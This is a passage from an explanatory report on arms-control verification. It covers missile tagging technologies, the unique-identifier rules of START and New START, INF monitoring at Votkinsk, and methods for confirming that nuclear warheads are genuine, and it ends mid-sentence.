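BDM also assessed tags from other national laboratories, and some of them looked more attractive on paper. The most elegant, developed at Pacific Northwest Laboratories, was an ultrasonic fingerprint of the missile itself, which left nothing to glue on or peel off. Many missile motors have casings of glass or graphite fibre set in epoxy, and no two patches are quite the same inside. A scanner sends pulses of sound into a patch 5 centimetres square and records 10,000 echoes. Scanning takes about 30 seconds, and the whole procedure takes about ten minutes.

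BDM tested the scanner on casing samples in the summer of 1991. It rarely matched two different patches, but two scans of the same patch sometimes differed as much as scans of different patches, so the system would have rejected genuine missiles. The results depended heavily on who operated the scanner and how precisely they repositioned it, particularly on fibreglass. Nobody knew how the echoes would change over years of storage. Most American missiles also had a layer of cork or similar material over the casing, which the sound could not penetrate. In October 1991 a scientist at the laboratory that had developed the method recommended shelving it.

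Los Alamos National Laboratory tried to identify a whole object by the way it vibrates. A small transducer sweeps through a range of frequencies while a second one records which frequencies make the object resonate. In July 1992 a team took more than 1,000 sets of readings from 16 Minuteman missiles and missile stages at an air force base in Utah. The readings repeated well as long as nobody touched the sensors, but removing the sensors and putting them back changed the readings so much that BDM could not confidently tell one missile from another, or even one type from another.

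Both methods show that intrinsic tags, which prevent transfer almost by definition, limit the inspector to whatever signal the material gives. The designers of the reflective particle tag, by contrast, could choose bright flakes and print alignment marks beside them.

A radio tag from the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory failed for nearly the opposite reason. It contained a small network of diodes, electronic parts that pass current mainly in one direction. When a transmitter swept across a band of microwave frequencies, the diodes sent back a distorted signal that differed from tag to tag. The circuit sat on a stiff ceramic plate, which someone could move to another missile without leaving a trace. The signal also drifted with temperature. BDM tried to prevent the tag from being moved by gluing the parts directly to the object, but this weakened the signal and did not reduce the drift.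 None of the matching methods BDM tried could handle the drift.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred a loop of optical fibres from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, because it could go round a missile without anything being stuck to it. The loop held 18 glass fibres. Nine of them met in a coupler where light leaked from one to another in a random pattern that gave each loop its identity, and the other nine would reveal a cut. The prototype's connectors and scanning device gave so much trouble that BDM never collected enough readings to show that the patterns were unique or repeatable. Its readings suggested that most of the light from one fibre usually came out of only two or three others. Specialists in Idaho who looked for ways to defeat the loop also found problems with the design. The Department of Energy withdrew it in June 1991 for more research.

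Livermore's other candidate, called Cornerstone, was an identity chip designed to encrypt its answers and detect movements of less than 10 micrometres. When BDM first reviewed it, Livermore had designed the chip but not put it into production. Hill and colleagues liked the low price and quick readings, but they describe a basic problem with such chips. Prying off a patch of resin breaks up its pattern, but the number in a chip has no physical connection with the surface beneath it, so a cheat might move the chip undamaged, or read out its data and put them in a second chip. The movement sensor was meant to solve this problem, but the version under review had no battery, to avoid maintenance, so it could not record when someone had disturbed it. Intelligence agencies also worried that the other side might use electronic tags to collect information secretly.

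Two cheaper ideas used labels. Pacific Northwest Laboratories photographed printed bar codes through a microscope and treated the irregularities of the ink as a fingerprint. In BDM's limited check, the areas outside the bars looked much alike on labels from the same print run, and only the ink inside the bars differed clearly. Inspectors also had to judge matches by eye, and BDM thought some of the differences were too subtle for that. Pacific Northwest also added a disc of hematite flakes to adhesive tape that tears when lifted. The tape went on easily, but it would not stick to a surface at −29 °C and had still not bonded properly to fibreglass after 72 hours. Discs with few flakes gave unreliable matches in the cold.

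BDM was developing its own tags, so it was not a neutral judge. In June 1991 it scored four systems for use on missiles in canisters. Its own two loop seals, which had reflecting flakes in the joint, came first and second, the reflective particle tag third and the ultrasonic fingerprint fourth. Eleven of the twelve people who had weighted the criteria worked for BDM. The faults BDM found in its rivals are better evidence than the ranking, because the laboratories or their sponsor reached similar conclusions about the ultrasonic and fibre systems.

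### Automatic and hand-held readers, 2009 to 2014

Sandia returned to the reflective particle tag once cameras and computers had improved. In *Reflective Particle Tag for Arms Control and Safeguards Authentication* (2009), Gonzales, Wang and colleagues replaced the old comparison of brightness with methods from computer vision. Their program finds thousands of small, distinctive regions in each picture, describes each region by 128 numbers, and looks for similar descriptions in the other picture. It then checks whether a single shift, rotation and change of scale would map the regions in one picture to within a pixel of their matches in the other.

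The tests made about 1.2 million comparisons between pictures of 244 tags, each lit from four directions. When two pictures showed the same tag under the same light, an average of 45 per cent of the regions matched. The lowest figure was 3.28 per cent, from an out-of-focus picture. Pictures that should not match never exceeded 0.46 per cent. In the final test, the program also rejected any pair that needed a large shift or turn to line up, because a properly aligned reader would not produce one. It accepted all 1,005 genuine pairs and no false ones. Changing the direction of the light by 90 degrees altered a picture as much as changing the tag, which supports Bauder's reasoning about depth.

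This is a very good result, but it does not demonstrate an error rate of one in a million. When a test produces no errors in n independent trials, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. For false acceptance, that limit is about 2.5 in a million, or somewhat higher because the 1.2 million comparisons used only 244 tags and so were not independent. For false rejection, which was tested on 1,005 genuine pairs, the limit is about 3 in 1,000. As in 1991, the test included no forgeries.

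The program also could not detect a small alteration to a tag, because it looked for just enough matching regions to identify the tag. This matters for seals, since someone could slit a tag along the edge of a lid, repair the cut, and might go undetected. Gonzales and colleagues planned to find such changes by subtracting the aligned pictures from each other. A year later, Merkle and colleagues were still developing ways to distinguish an accidental scratch from a deliberate cut.

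Merkle and colleagues built a reader that ran from a laptop and needed only a few mouse clicks. They tried it 1,543 times on three tags, removing and repositioning it before each reading. It completed 86 per cent of the trials and confirmed the tag each time, so the operators were positioning it accurately enough. At that rate, an inspector checking 40 tags would have to repeat five or six readings. Nearly three-quarters of the failures happened because the software could not read the printed label that identified which stored pictures to use. The team suggested replacing the printed letters with a bar code. The trials used only genuine tags, so they did not measure false acceptance.

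By this time the standard reader locked onto a frame around the tag. The frame kept out daylight and made alignment easy, but it needed a flat surface, and some owners will not let an inspector's equipment touch a weapon. In *Development of a Non-contact Reader System for Reflective Particle Tags* (2013), Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues tried to design a handheld reader that needed no frame. The standard reader picked up only flakes whose tilt was within about a degree of the ideal, so a slight wobble of the hand would change the whole pattern. They widened the beams of light and the lens opening to make a small tilt matter less. This would also make the reader more tolerant of a forgery whose flakes were slightly askew, so they proposed recording each flake's shape as well as its position.

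A working model followed a year later. *Non-Contact Handheld Reader for Reflective Particle Tags* (Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues, 2014) describes a ring with handles, three lamps and a fast camera, which the operator holds about 10 centimetres above the tag. A screen shows two sets of cross hairs and a kind of spirit level. When they line up, the camera takes about 100 pictures in just over a second and the computer keeps the sharpest. In tests on two tags, 8 to 36 per cent of the features matched for the right tag and almost none for the wrong one. The team had set the pass mark at 5 per cent, which it calls arbitrary.

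The new reader measured a flake's tilt less precisely than the docked one, to within 6 degrees rather than 1.7, but its sharper camera recorded more about the flakes' shapes and positions. The team roughly calculated that these changes made the new system about three times as secure overall. That calculation measures how much information the pictures contain, not how hard it would be for a forger to reproduce enough of it to reach the 5 per cent mark. Smartt and colleagues acknowledge that no formal method exists for measuring security in absolute terms.

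### What a matching tag leaves open

A match shows that the patch of resin is the one recorded earlier. If the resin is firmly attached, the surface under it is probably the same too. As with any tag, a match cannot show that the object was genuine to begin with. It also does not show that the object is still complete, because someone could remove the guidance system through a hatch at the other end and leave every flake in place.

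The ultrasonic fingerprint has the same limit, because it samples 5 centimetres of casing. The resonance method was the only design in the programme that responded to the whole object. When Los Alamos tested three outwardly identical objects with different fillings, Hill and colleagues saw major differences between the readings, even though two of the fillings had very similar mechanical properties. A more repeatable version might therefore reveal that someone had emptied a casing since the last visit.

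## What identifiers did START and New START use, and why not the high-security tags?

In December 1989, American negotiators showed the Soviet delegation the reflective particle tag, Sandia's patch of resin and mineral flakes. The two sides were negotiating the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which would limit intercontinental missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers. The United States had proposed tags for missiles that travel by road or rail, but according to *Verification Technologies* (1991), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, it had no particular tag to offer until well into the negotiations.

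START, which the two presidents signed on 31 July 1991, contained no such tag. It relied on a production number that each side put on its own missiles. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, used the same method for more kinds of weapon. Production numbers have the same weakness as the painted numbers in the tank example, because the owner can put the same number on two weapons. Any protection against this had to come from the accompanying records and inspections.

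### START: numbers for mobile missiles

START's rules for unique identifiers take up less than two pages, in Annex 6 to the treaty's inspection protocol (the US State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*). A unique identifier was a non-repeating production number of letters and digits, or a copy of one. The inspected side applied it "using its own technology", so the inspectors brought no resin, lamp or reading device.

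Only intercontinental missiles for mobile launchers needed a number, since those are the ones that inspectors might count twice. The place for the number depended on the missile:

- If the missile was in a launch canister and already existed when the presidents signed the treaty, the number went on the canister.
- If a missile in a canister left the factory after that date, the canister had one number and the missile's first stage had another. The owner had to declare which stage went with which canister, and could not change either number.
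- If the missile had no canister, or the owner kept it in separate stages, the number went on the first stage.

The declared link between stage and canister was the closest START came to a check on swapping. If the owner declared that canister 118 held stage 204 and later put a different missile in the canister, the stage number would no longer match the declaration. But inspectors could read the stage number only if it was visible without opening the canister, or if the owner removed the missile to eliminate it. A swap could therefore go unnoticed for the missile's whole service life, and an owner that repainted the stage number might never have to explain it. The older missiles had no second number to compare.

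Inspectors could read the numbers on most of their visits, including the first checks of each side's declaration, later checks of updates, visits to new sites, and inspections after a dispersal, in which mobile missiles left their bases. They could also read them when the owner converted or eliminated missiles. A member of the host's escort chose where the inspectors read from, but the spot had to allow an accurate reading. If the number was out of sight, the owner had to copy it onto a visible part of the surface.

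A missile's record began at the factory. Some missile plants had foreign monitors stationed permanently at the gate. At Votkinsk in Russia, American monitors also X-rayed the canisters to check what was in them. Before a new mobile missile left one of these plants, the owner had to tell the monitors its number. After that, under the US State Department's *Notification Protocol*, the owner had five days to report any change in its declared data. For a mobile missile, the report had to include the missile's number, the location and the date of the change.

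*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a life-cycle system. Each treaty-limited item has an entry from the day it comes under the treaty until it is eliminated or converted, and inspectors check some of the entries. In such a system, the number mainly shows which entry belongs to which missile and does little to prove that the missile is the original one.

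### New START: numbers for every missile and bomber

New START extended the numbers to every intercontinental missile, submarine missile and heavy bomber. Under the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, the owner again applied the number with its own technology, chose its size, and could never change it. The owner put a missile's number on the first stage and repeated it on the canister or container, which was simpler than START's pair of linked numbers. When a missile was in its launcher, the owner also had to copy the number onto the launcher or, for land-based missiles, near it.

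The first stage was a sensible place for the number because it is large and the missile can't fly without it. Fetter and Garwin chose a tank's turret for the same reasons. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the first stage also counted as the whole missile if the owner kept its missiles as separate stages, as the United States did.

The treaty counted a canister as containing a missile from the time the canister first left the site where the owner had loaded it until the owner launched the missile or took it out for elimination. The owner therefore couldn't hide a missile by claiming that its canister was empty, but could still present an empty canister as the declared missile.

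Inspectors' right to read a missile's number depended on whether the missile was in a launcher. They could read the number of every missile in storage at the site they were visiting, except missiles in certain test launchers. For missiles in launchers, they could read only the number of the one they had chosen for a warhead count. An escort decided where the inspectors stood, as under START.

The annex required the owner to copy a submarine missile's number "directly on" the launcher, which was difficult in practice because the launcher is a tube inside the hull with a hatch on top. The two countries settled the matter in November 2013 in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where they dealt with problems in carrying out the treaty. The commission's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on the Replication of Unique Identifiers* let the owner put the number on a sign attached to a stand or cone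 next to the hatch. If the owner put a temporary shelter over the tube for the inspection, the number also had to be visible inside the shelter.

A numbered cone beside a hatch is far less secure than a reflective particle tag. Anyone can carry the cone to the next hatch, and it shows only which missile the owner claims is below. This is reasonable if the number is meant to let inspectors find the right line in the database, but it would not protect against a swap.

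### One number on two missiles

Suppose the New START database lists a road-mobile missile with the number 4417 at base A. The owner secretly builds another missile and paints 4417 on its first stage and canister. New START did not limit the number of missiles in storage, so the extra missile would not break a numerical limit until the owner put it in a launcher. But the treaty required the owner to declare every missile, so hiding this one would already be a violation.

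The first chance to detect a duplicate missile is at the factory. New START required 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left the plant. If the owner announced a second 4417, the duplicate would be obvious from the database, so the owner sends no notice. Notifications alone can't reveal this, because the other side also receives no notice when there is no missile. But a satellite may photograph the missile as it leaves. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains that advance notices help each side follow missile movements with its satellites, and a missile that leaves without one is suspicious whatever its number. Under START, the monitors at the gate would have provided a second check if the missile came from a plant they watched, but New START had no permanent monitors.

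If the missile leaves the factory unseen, the number starts to matter when the owner brings it to a declared site. Suppose it goes into a storage building at base B. Inspectors arrive at short notice, read the numbers of all the stored missiles and find 4417, which should be at base A. The owner may reply that the missile has just moved and that the notification is on its way. This excuse makes ordinary serial numbers weak evidence, but here it works for only five days, because the owner must report a change within that time.

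The inspectors might not have to wait five days. If they announced at the start of their trip that they intended a second inspection, they could name base A as the next site before finishing at base B. The host then had 24 hours to get them there. Two missiles with the same number, one at each base, would be hard to explain except as cheating.

The inspection rules gave the owner some room to move the original 4417 out of base A during those 24 hours. Some bases consisted of several separate areas linked by roads that did not count as part of the inspection site. Inspectors had no right to examine a canister or vehicle on such a road unless it arrived at the site while they were there. A satellite might see a launcher leaving, but it would be poorly suited to reading the number on a canister.

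A more careful owner would never show both missiles at once. It would keep the extra missile in a tunnel, bring it to base A when the original was out of sight, and later swap them back. The number inspectors read at base A would always match the database. The owner could also send the extra missile to a declared repair depot as 4417 and report the move correctly, and the movement records would look like those of a single ordinary missile.

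A hidden missile with a duplicate number therefore doesn't need the secret repair system that was supposed to make cheating expensive. A reflective particle tag on the casing would have prevented this, because the extra missile would fail its first reading at the depot. Its owner could keep it hidden in the tunnel but could not easily maintain it.

Inspecting missiles in launchers would do little to expose the duplicate. If a base has 30 such missiles and inspectors read the number of one per visit, they have a one in 30 chance each time of choosing a particular missile. They would need about 20 visits for an even chance of choosing it at least once, since 1 − (29/30)²⁰ is about 0.49. New START allowed each side ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons, so 20 visits would use up two years' allowance. Even then, the number would be evidence of cheating only if it differed from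 the one on the list. Counting the launchers is a better way to detect an extra missile at such a base.

The movement records become more useful at the end of the original missile's life. Inspectors could read the numbers of eliminated solid-fuelled missiles, and once the original was eliminated, no missile should have the number 4417. The owner would have to give the extra missile another number that was still in use, or keep it hidden permanently. If the missile had gone into a tunnel when it was built and never left, no inspection at a declared site would find it. Finding it would take a leak or a satellite image of its journey to the tunnel.

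### Why the negotiators settled for numbers

There is little evidence of why the treaties used production numbers instead of tags. Hill and colleagues, whose programme was developing the tags, mention that American and Soviet attitudes to unique identifiers changed during the negotiations, but they do not explain the change. Nor do they say why the Pentagon ordered them to stop developing the reflective particle tag, a little over three months before START was signed.

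One likely reason is that in 1989 neither the reflective particle tag nor any of its rivals was ready for production or field use, while production numbers needed no development. The policy was also new. Until that year, the official American position was that START should ban mobile intercontinental missiles altogether, which would have left nothing to tag.

The designers also knew little about how inspectors would use a tag. BDM first collected the requirements for START tags in a single document in October 1990, ten months after the demonstration to the Soviet delegation. In April 1991 it recommended relaxing some environmental standards, partly because nobody yet knew what the inspection rules would be. Strict standards might have unnecessarily ruled out cheaper commercial parts.

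The Office of Technology Assessment saw this as part of a wider problem. American officials had long assumed that the Soviet Union would never accept extensive inspections, so they had paid for little research on how to carry them out. Once inspections became possible, officials designed the rules while negotiating and then asked the laboratories for equipment at short notice. Researchers complained that the problems were badly specified, while officials found some proposals unusable or needlessly complex and costly.

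Tags were the office's main example of research that concentrated on a device and neglected the system around it. The laboratories had developed a sophisticated tag and its reader, but had done much less work on who would read the tag, when and where they would read it, and how to draw conclusions from the results. The negotiators devoted most of Annex 6 to these matters, and produced a detailed procedure for reading a very simple identifier.

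This account does not fully explain what happened to the tag. The office did not name tags among the proposals that officials had found unusable. Its study, published in May 1991 before the treaty was complete, still described tagging as an American proposal. The research was not short of money by then either, as the Defense Nuclear Agency's budget for verification technology had risen from about $35 million in 1990 to about $107 million in 1991.

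Readiness is a much weaker explanation for New START, because by 2010 Sandia had its laptop reader and new matching software. Cost is more relevant. Mayhew and colleagues, who include a former Soviet and Russian negotiator, report that cost was the main reason the two countries replaced START in 2009 instead of extending it. Both countries wanted less burdensome checks, and the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) describes the result as less costly and complex than START's system. Cost here includes the disruption to a base during an inspection as well as the price of equipment. Governments trying to shorten inspections had little reason to add a tag that took time to apply and read. But this evidence is about the treaty as a whole, and it can't explain a decision made in 1991.

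Intrusiveness probably mattered in both treaties. Mayhew and colleagues point out that each side has to accept the same inspections it demands of the other, and that detailed information about weapons can help an enemy target them. Inspectors using the original equipment to read a reflective particle tag had to line up a device on the missile itself. With a production number, the owner's staff do all the handling and inspectors read the number from a place the owner has chosen. A military commander would understandably prefer that, although this is an inference from the rules and not a reason either government gave.

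The negotiators may have considered the simple numbers sufficient because missiles are large. Mayhew and colleagues say that the first stages of strategic missiles are probably easier to verify than small objects such as warheads. A missile stage comes from a large factory and needs a special vehicle to move it, so satellites and advance notices can partly replace a tag. This is the most convincing argument for the negotiators' choice, though it is stronger for missiles in silos than for mobile missiles, which armies build to be hard to find. It would not apply to a treaty on warheads, where satellites would be less useful and inspectors would have to depend more on identifying each item.

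### Tanks and aircraft in Europe

The best evidence about whether tags were negotiable comes from the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in November 1990. It limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Fetter and Garwin had argued for tags because human inspectors alone could hardly monitor so much equipment across 21 countries.

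The American government had decided against tags for this treaty by February 1990, nine months before the signing. The Defense Nuclear Agency still continued the research. In August 1990 BDM delivered a study comparing 17 tagging systems, some as simple as bar codes and adhesive labels. BDM recommended a field trial as soon as possible.

In the planned trial, soldiers would tag 20 to 40 vehicles during an already scheduled exercise to see whether the tags survived and remained readable. BDM looked at 65 commercial products, and many manufacturers offered to lend equipment for free. But according to Hill and colleagues, staff at Army headquarters and the Joint Chiefs of Staff strongly opposed the trial, which made it hard even to find a place for it. The work stopped in November 1990 for lack of a Pentagon sponsor, after BDM had spent about $102,000 on the plan.

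In August 1991 BDM told the agency that it considered tagging a large share of the equipment in operational units "impractical and probably non-negotiable". It also doubted that future talks would produce agreement on any kind of tagging, even tracking ordinary serial numbers. This was a contractor's forecast rather than a report of what other governments had refused. The opposition that Hill and colleagues document came from the American armed forces, which would have had to accept tags on their own tanks too.

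The treaty used serial numbers only for equipment due to be destroyed. When inspectors came to watch the destruction, the owner had to give them a list of the serial numbers in that batch. The inspectors could read the numbers on the vehicles and attach special tags to the vehicles. The owner did not have to provide lists for batches that nobody inspected or for equipment still in service.

This was useful because an owner could claim credit twice for destroying the same tank, or present one vehicle before the work and another afterwards. BDM proposed that NATO keep a database of every destroyed vehicle's serial number and check each new batch against it. For large batches, it suggested reading enough numbers to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting cheating that affected 5 per cent of the vehicles, which takes 59 vehicles by the sampling formula given earlier. BDM thought that combat aircraft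 and attack helicopters warranted something better than serial numbers, and recommended tamper-proof tags to monitor their destruction.

### The end of New START

New START came into force on 5 February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Both countries had made the required reductions by February 2018, and in 2021 they extended the treaty to 5 February 2026.

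By the State Department's count, the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by February 2023, an average of nearly six a day. Almost all the inspections took place in New START's first nine years, when each side used its full allowance of 18 a year. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so for the next three years the two governments kept updating a database that neither could check on site.

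In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, though it promised to keep to the numerical limits. That June, the United States stopped sending its own notifications about the status and location of missiles and launchers. The treaty expired in February 2026, and according to Mayhew and colleagues, nothing had replaced it as of April.

The production numbers are presumably still on the missiles, but the last shared record of where each missile belonged is now more than three years old. If inspections began again, finding a number at an unexpected base would prove very little, because the owner could say the missile had moved since 2023. A reflective particle tag would still show whether the missile had been tagged before the suspension, but not where it had been since.

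## How did inspectors check items they could not open or touch?

Tags and production numbers are useful only if someone has first confirmed that the item is real. The simplest way to do that is to open it, but owners of nuclear weapons rarely allow this because a close view of a missile or warhead can reveal how it works. Inspectors have therefore relied mostly on measurements from outside, and owners have negotiated over how much each measurement may reveal.

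### The banned missile and its lookalike

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. It did not cover the SS-25, an intercontinental missile. The Soviet Union planned to keep assembling the SS-25 at Votkinsk, the factory in the Urals that had also assembled the SS-20.

The two missiles were hard to tell apart from outside. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the Pentagon's 1993 history of the treaty's inspections, they had similar first stages and left the factory in canisters of similar size and weight, on similar railcars. The SS-20, however, had two stages and three warheads, while the SS-25 had three stages and one warhead. The SS-25's second stage was also longer, at 3.07 metres compared with 2.87 metres for the SS-20's.

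American negotiators feared that the Soviet Union might hide an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister. It could do this at the factory, or later at a base, since it planned to convert some SS-20 bases for the SS-25. Under the treaty, inspectors measured the missile at the factory, and at the bases they looked for signs of the number of warheads.

### The factory gate at Votkinsk

The first 24 American inspectors arrived at Votkinsk on 2 July 1988. Up to 30 inspectors at a time could stay there and watch the gate day and night, and the monitoring could continue for up to 13 years. They could patrol the fence, but they had no right to enter the plant.

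The gate had one railway line and one road. The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which the two governments signed in December 1989, sets out how the inspectors worked there. Infrared sensors measured each vehicle, and the inspectors could look inside any railcar at least 14 metres long. They could use a tape to measure a missile that had no canister, but they needed CargoScan for a missile inside one.

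CargoScan was a large X-ray machine. A cable pulled the railcar through it at 15 to 18 centimetres a second, so a 14-metre load took about a minute and a half to pass. A fixed accelerator sent a thin, fan-shaped beam through the car, the canister and the missile, and detectors on the far side built up a picture strip by strip. Each point in the picture represented about 7 millimetres, so the 20-centimetre difference between the two missiles' second stages would span about 28 points. In December 1989, however, the two sides had still not agreed on separate equipment for measuring the SS-25's second stage inside its canister.

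The inspectors wanted the missile's length and diameter, but an X-ray picture can show much more. According to Dickerman, Doerner and colleagues in *New Radiation Hodoscope Developments for Arms Control Treaty Verification*, an owner would want to keep some parts of a rocket motor out of the picture, such as the region along the central axis, which might reveal the motor's internal design, and the space between the stages, including the nozzles. The memorandum applied the same principle to a machine that the Soviet side might install at an American plant. The Soviet side would first have to describe the features that prevented the machine from imaging the excluded parts.

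Dickerman and colleagues, who worked at Argonne National Laboratory, proposed an alternative that would not take a full picture at all. They placed a weak radioactive source on one side of the missile and short rows of detectors on the other, only where the edges of the missile's shadow should fall. Each detector measures the share of the radiation that gets through:

T = (D − C) / (B − A)

B and D are the counts with the source open, first without the missile and then with it. A and C are the matching background counts with the source closed. Subtracting C from D removes any radiation from the missile itself.

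The team tried this on the spent first stage of an American Peacekeeper missile. They filled it with sand to imitate the fuel and put imitation canister and railcar walls around it. T fell by a factor of about five at the edge of the motor, which made the edge easy to locate. Extra material could not hide the edge, because it would cast its own shadow and make the motor look larger. Each measurement took a minute. A worker at the missile's position would have reached the annual radiation limit after 2,500 hours, compared with a few seconds in the Votkinsk beam. The test showed that inspectors can check a motor's size without recording its interior, although it used only one missile stage and the team knew where the edges were.

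CargoScan started late. On 1 March 1990 a missile came out on a railcar before Soviet officials had accepted that the machine was ready for use. The two sides kept the car in a building at the gate, under American observation, while their governments discussed the problem. On 9 March the Soviet side took it away without an X-ray, though the Americans had the canister opened first. Two more missiles left that day after only a manual inspection. The US Secretary of State protested, experts from both countries spent five days at Votkinsk, and by the end of the month CargoScan was running under revised procedures.

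For about 20 months, the inspectors had no routine X-rays, but eight times a year they could choose a canister and have its cap opened. If 80 canisters left in a year and one held an SS-20, eight random openings would have had a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If eight held SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would have been about 59 per cent. The openings were therefore a reasonable deterrent to restarting production, but were unlikely to reveal a single hidden missile.

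Owners do not always prefer machine scans to visual inspection. At the American plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile, the United States let Soviet inspectors look at every missile stage above a certain size that left the plant. The two sides agreed not to install an X-ray machine there for the time being.

### Telling one warhead from three

At the converted bases, which had no CargoScan, each SS-25 sat in a sealed canister on its launcher. The inspectors used a portable detector to count the fast neutrons coming through the canister wall, because three warheads give a different pattern from one. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a Sandia conference paper, calls this the treaty's only verification provision on nuclear components. The detector did not exist when the two sides signed the treaty. According to the Office of Technology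 Assessment, Sandia needed about a year to finish it.

The inspectors first needed a reference reading for each type of missile. An American team visited an SS-20 base and an SS-25 base in the summer of 1989 to obtain them, as *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, another chapter of the Pentagon history, recounts. The procedure in the memorandum was as follows:

1. The Soviet side presented nine canisters of each type, and the Americans chose two of each.
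2. The two sides took readings at 57 points on a half-metre grid under the front of each canister, at nine points along the top and at seven down one side. They could add up to 24 more points underneath.
3. They took two readings at every point, and a third if the first two differed by more than 30 per cent.
4. The Americans chose one canister of each type for the Soviet side to open, and looked inside to confirm which missile it held.

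The last step mattered most. Without it, the Soviet side could have presented SS-20s as SS-25s, and inspectors would later have accepted more SS-20s because they matched the ones presented earlier.

On an ordinary inspection, the American inspectors chose up to ten measurement points under the canister and four on top. If every reading was within 50 per cent of the SS-25 reference, they accepted the missile as permitted. If any reading fell outside that range, the Soviet side had to open the canister. Even when all the readings matched, the inspectors picked one canister at the base to be opened.

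A margin of 50 per cent should still separate one warhead from three, since three similar warheads should emit roughly three times as many neutrons as one. The measurement revealed little about how the warhead was built because it was only a neutron count at up to 14 places. It also could not identify the missile, so an SS-20 with two of its warheads removed, or a dummy with a suitable neutron source inside, might have come much closer to passing. The random opening was the protection against such tricks.

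The Soviet side might fear that the detector collected other secrets, and the Americans might fear that someone would alter it between inspections. The memorandum therefore required the Americans to bring three detectors. The Soviet side chose one to buy and had 30 days to study it. The other two stayed in the Soviet Union in sealed containers, inside a store that neither side could open alone. Before each inspection, the Americans had up to four hours to examine the containers and the detectors. If someone had tampered with all the containers, the inspectors could use a newly imported detector, but only after the Soviet side had examined it.

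Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* traces New START's neutron detectors back to this equipment. Under New START, though, inspectors used the detectors to confirm that objects the owner had declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear. Owners can accept this more easily, because a reading no higher than the background reveals nothing about a warhead.

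Researchers have continued to develop such absence checks. *Nuclear Arms Control & Verification* (Glaser, 2024) describes an exercise that the UN's disarmament research institute held with the Swiss armed forces in March 2023. At a former military site in Menzingen, participants practised using neutron and gamma-ray measurements to confirm that no nuclear weapons were present. Their instruments stored no data and did not display energy spectra, which can reveal what a weapon is made of.

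### How can an inspector know that a warhead is genuine?

Confirming that a declared warhead is genuine is harder, because the measurements that would prove it would also reveal its design. There are two main methods.

An attribute check tests for features that a genuine warhead should have, such as the presence of plutonium and a plutonium mass above an agreed threshold. Inspectors do not need a sample warhead for comparison, but a cheat who knows which features they test for can build a fake that has them. A lump of plutonium above the threshold might pass even though it could never explode.

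In a template comparison, inspectors measure a warhead they already trust and compare later items with that record. A fake warhead has to match the whole pattern instead of meeting a few thresholds. But the template is highly secret because it describes a real warhead in detail.

Either method can use an information barrier, a set of electronics between the detector and the inspector. It processes the full measurement but shows the inspector only a yes or a no, usually as a green or red light. The owner has to be sure that nothing else leaks out, and the inspector that nobody has hidden a switch inside that turns the light green for a dummy. Both sides therefore want to examine the equipment thoroughly, and each worries that the other might tamper with it afterwards.

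A barrier cannot correct a bad template: if the owner supplies a dummy as the reference item, every identical dummy will pass and a genuine warhead will fail. Inspectors could check the SS-25 reference by opening a canister, but no owner would open a warhead for them. One alternative is to choose the reference warhead at random from missiles on duty, since a state that had put dummies on those missiles would have weakened its own defences. The parties would then have to keep that warhead, or the template made from it, under seal.

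A team led by the physicist Peter Marleau at Sandia tried to let inspectors watch the measurement without learning anything secret. R&D World's *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements* (2017) describes the team's method, called CONFIDANTE, and the earlier Princeton design they were responding to.

In the Princeton design, the owner loads the detectors in advance with the complement of the expected measurement. Suppose a genuine warhead should add 300 counts to a detector and the agreed total is 1,000. The owner loads 700, and a genuine warhead brings the total to 1,000, give or take random noise. The inspector sees the same total at every detector and learns nothing about the pattern of counts from the warhead. Marleau objects that the owner has to prepare the detectors and run the measurement out of the inspector's reach, so the inspector has little reason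 to trust the result.

CONFIDANTE compares two objects directly. They stand on opposite sides of a rotating cylinder that has a pattern of openings and a single detector inside. The pattern on one half of the cylinder is the inverse of the pattern on the other, so when the cylinder lets through radiation from part of one object, it blocks radiation from the matching part of the other. If the first object contributes f(θ) counts when the cylinder is at angle θ, an identical object contributes K − f(θ), where K is a constant. The total is always K, so the detector shows a steady rate. If the objects differ, the rate rises and falls as the cylinder turns.

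The team tested this at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with two identical hemispheres of plutonium dioxide, and the rate stayed steady apart from random noise. When the team used two different objects, the signals did not cancel. This is good evidence that the principle works, but a hemisphere is much simpler than a warhead, and the researchers knew beforehand which pair should match. The article gives no error rates.

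The method also carried a risk for the owner, because if two genuine warheads were slightly out of line, the signal could reveal part of their outline. Marleau suggested reducing the data to a single number that shows only whether the rate is consistent with random noise. This would protect the design but remove some of the openness that made the method attractive to inspectors.

CONFIDANTE still needs a trusted item, which Marleau calls a "golden" warhead, because two identical dummies would cancel just as well as two real warheads. Once both sides accept the golden warhead, they can compare any number of other warheads with it.

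### A tag that stays beside the warhead

Measuring every warhead would be slow and intrusive, and under a treaty that limits numbers, inspectors also have to check the count. The buddy tag, the detached tag mentioned earlier, helps only with the count. Sandia first designed it for missiles in the early 1990s, and it was about the size of a briefcase. Between 2015 and 2017, Sandia and Princeton adapted it for warheads with a State Department grant of about $150,000.

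At the start of the treaty, each side gives the other one tag for every declared warhead. When a warhead moves to another site, a tag has to go with it. It doesn't matter which tag. DeLand and colleagues then describe a short-notice inspection:

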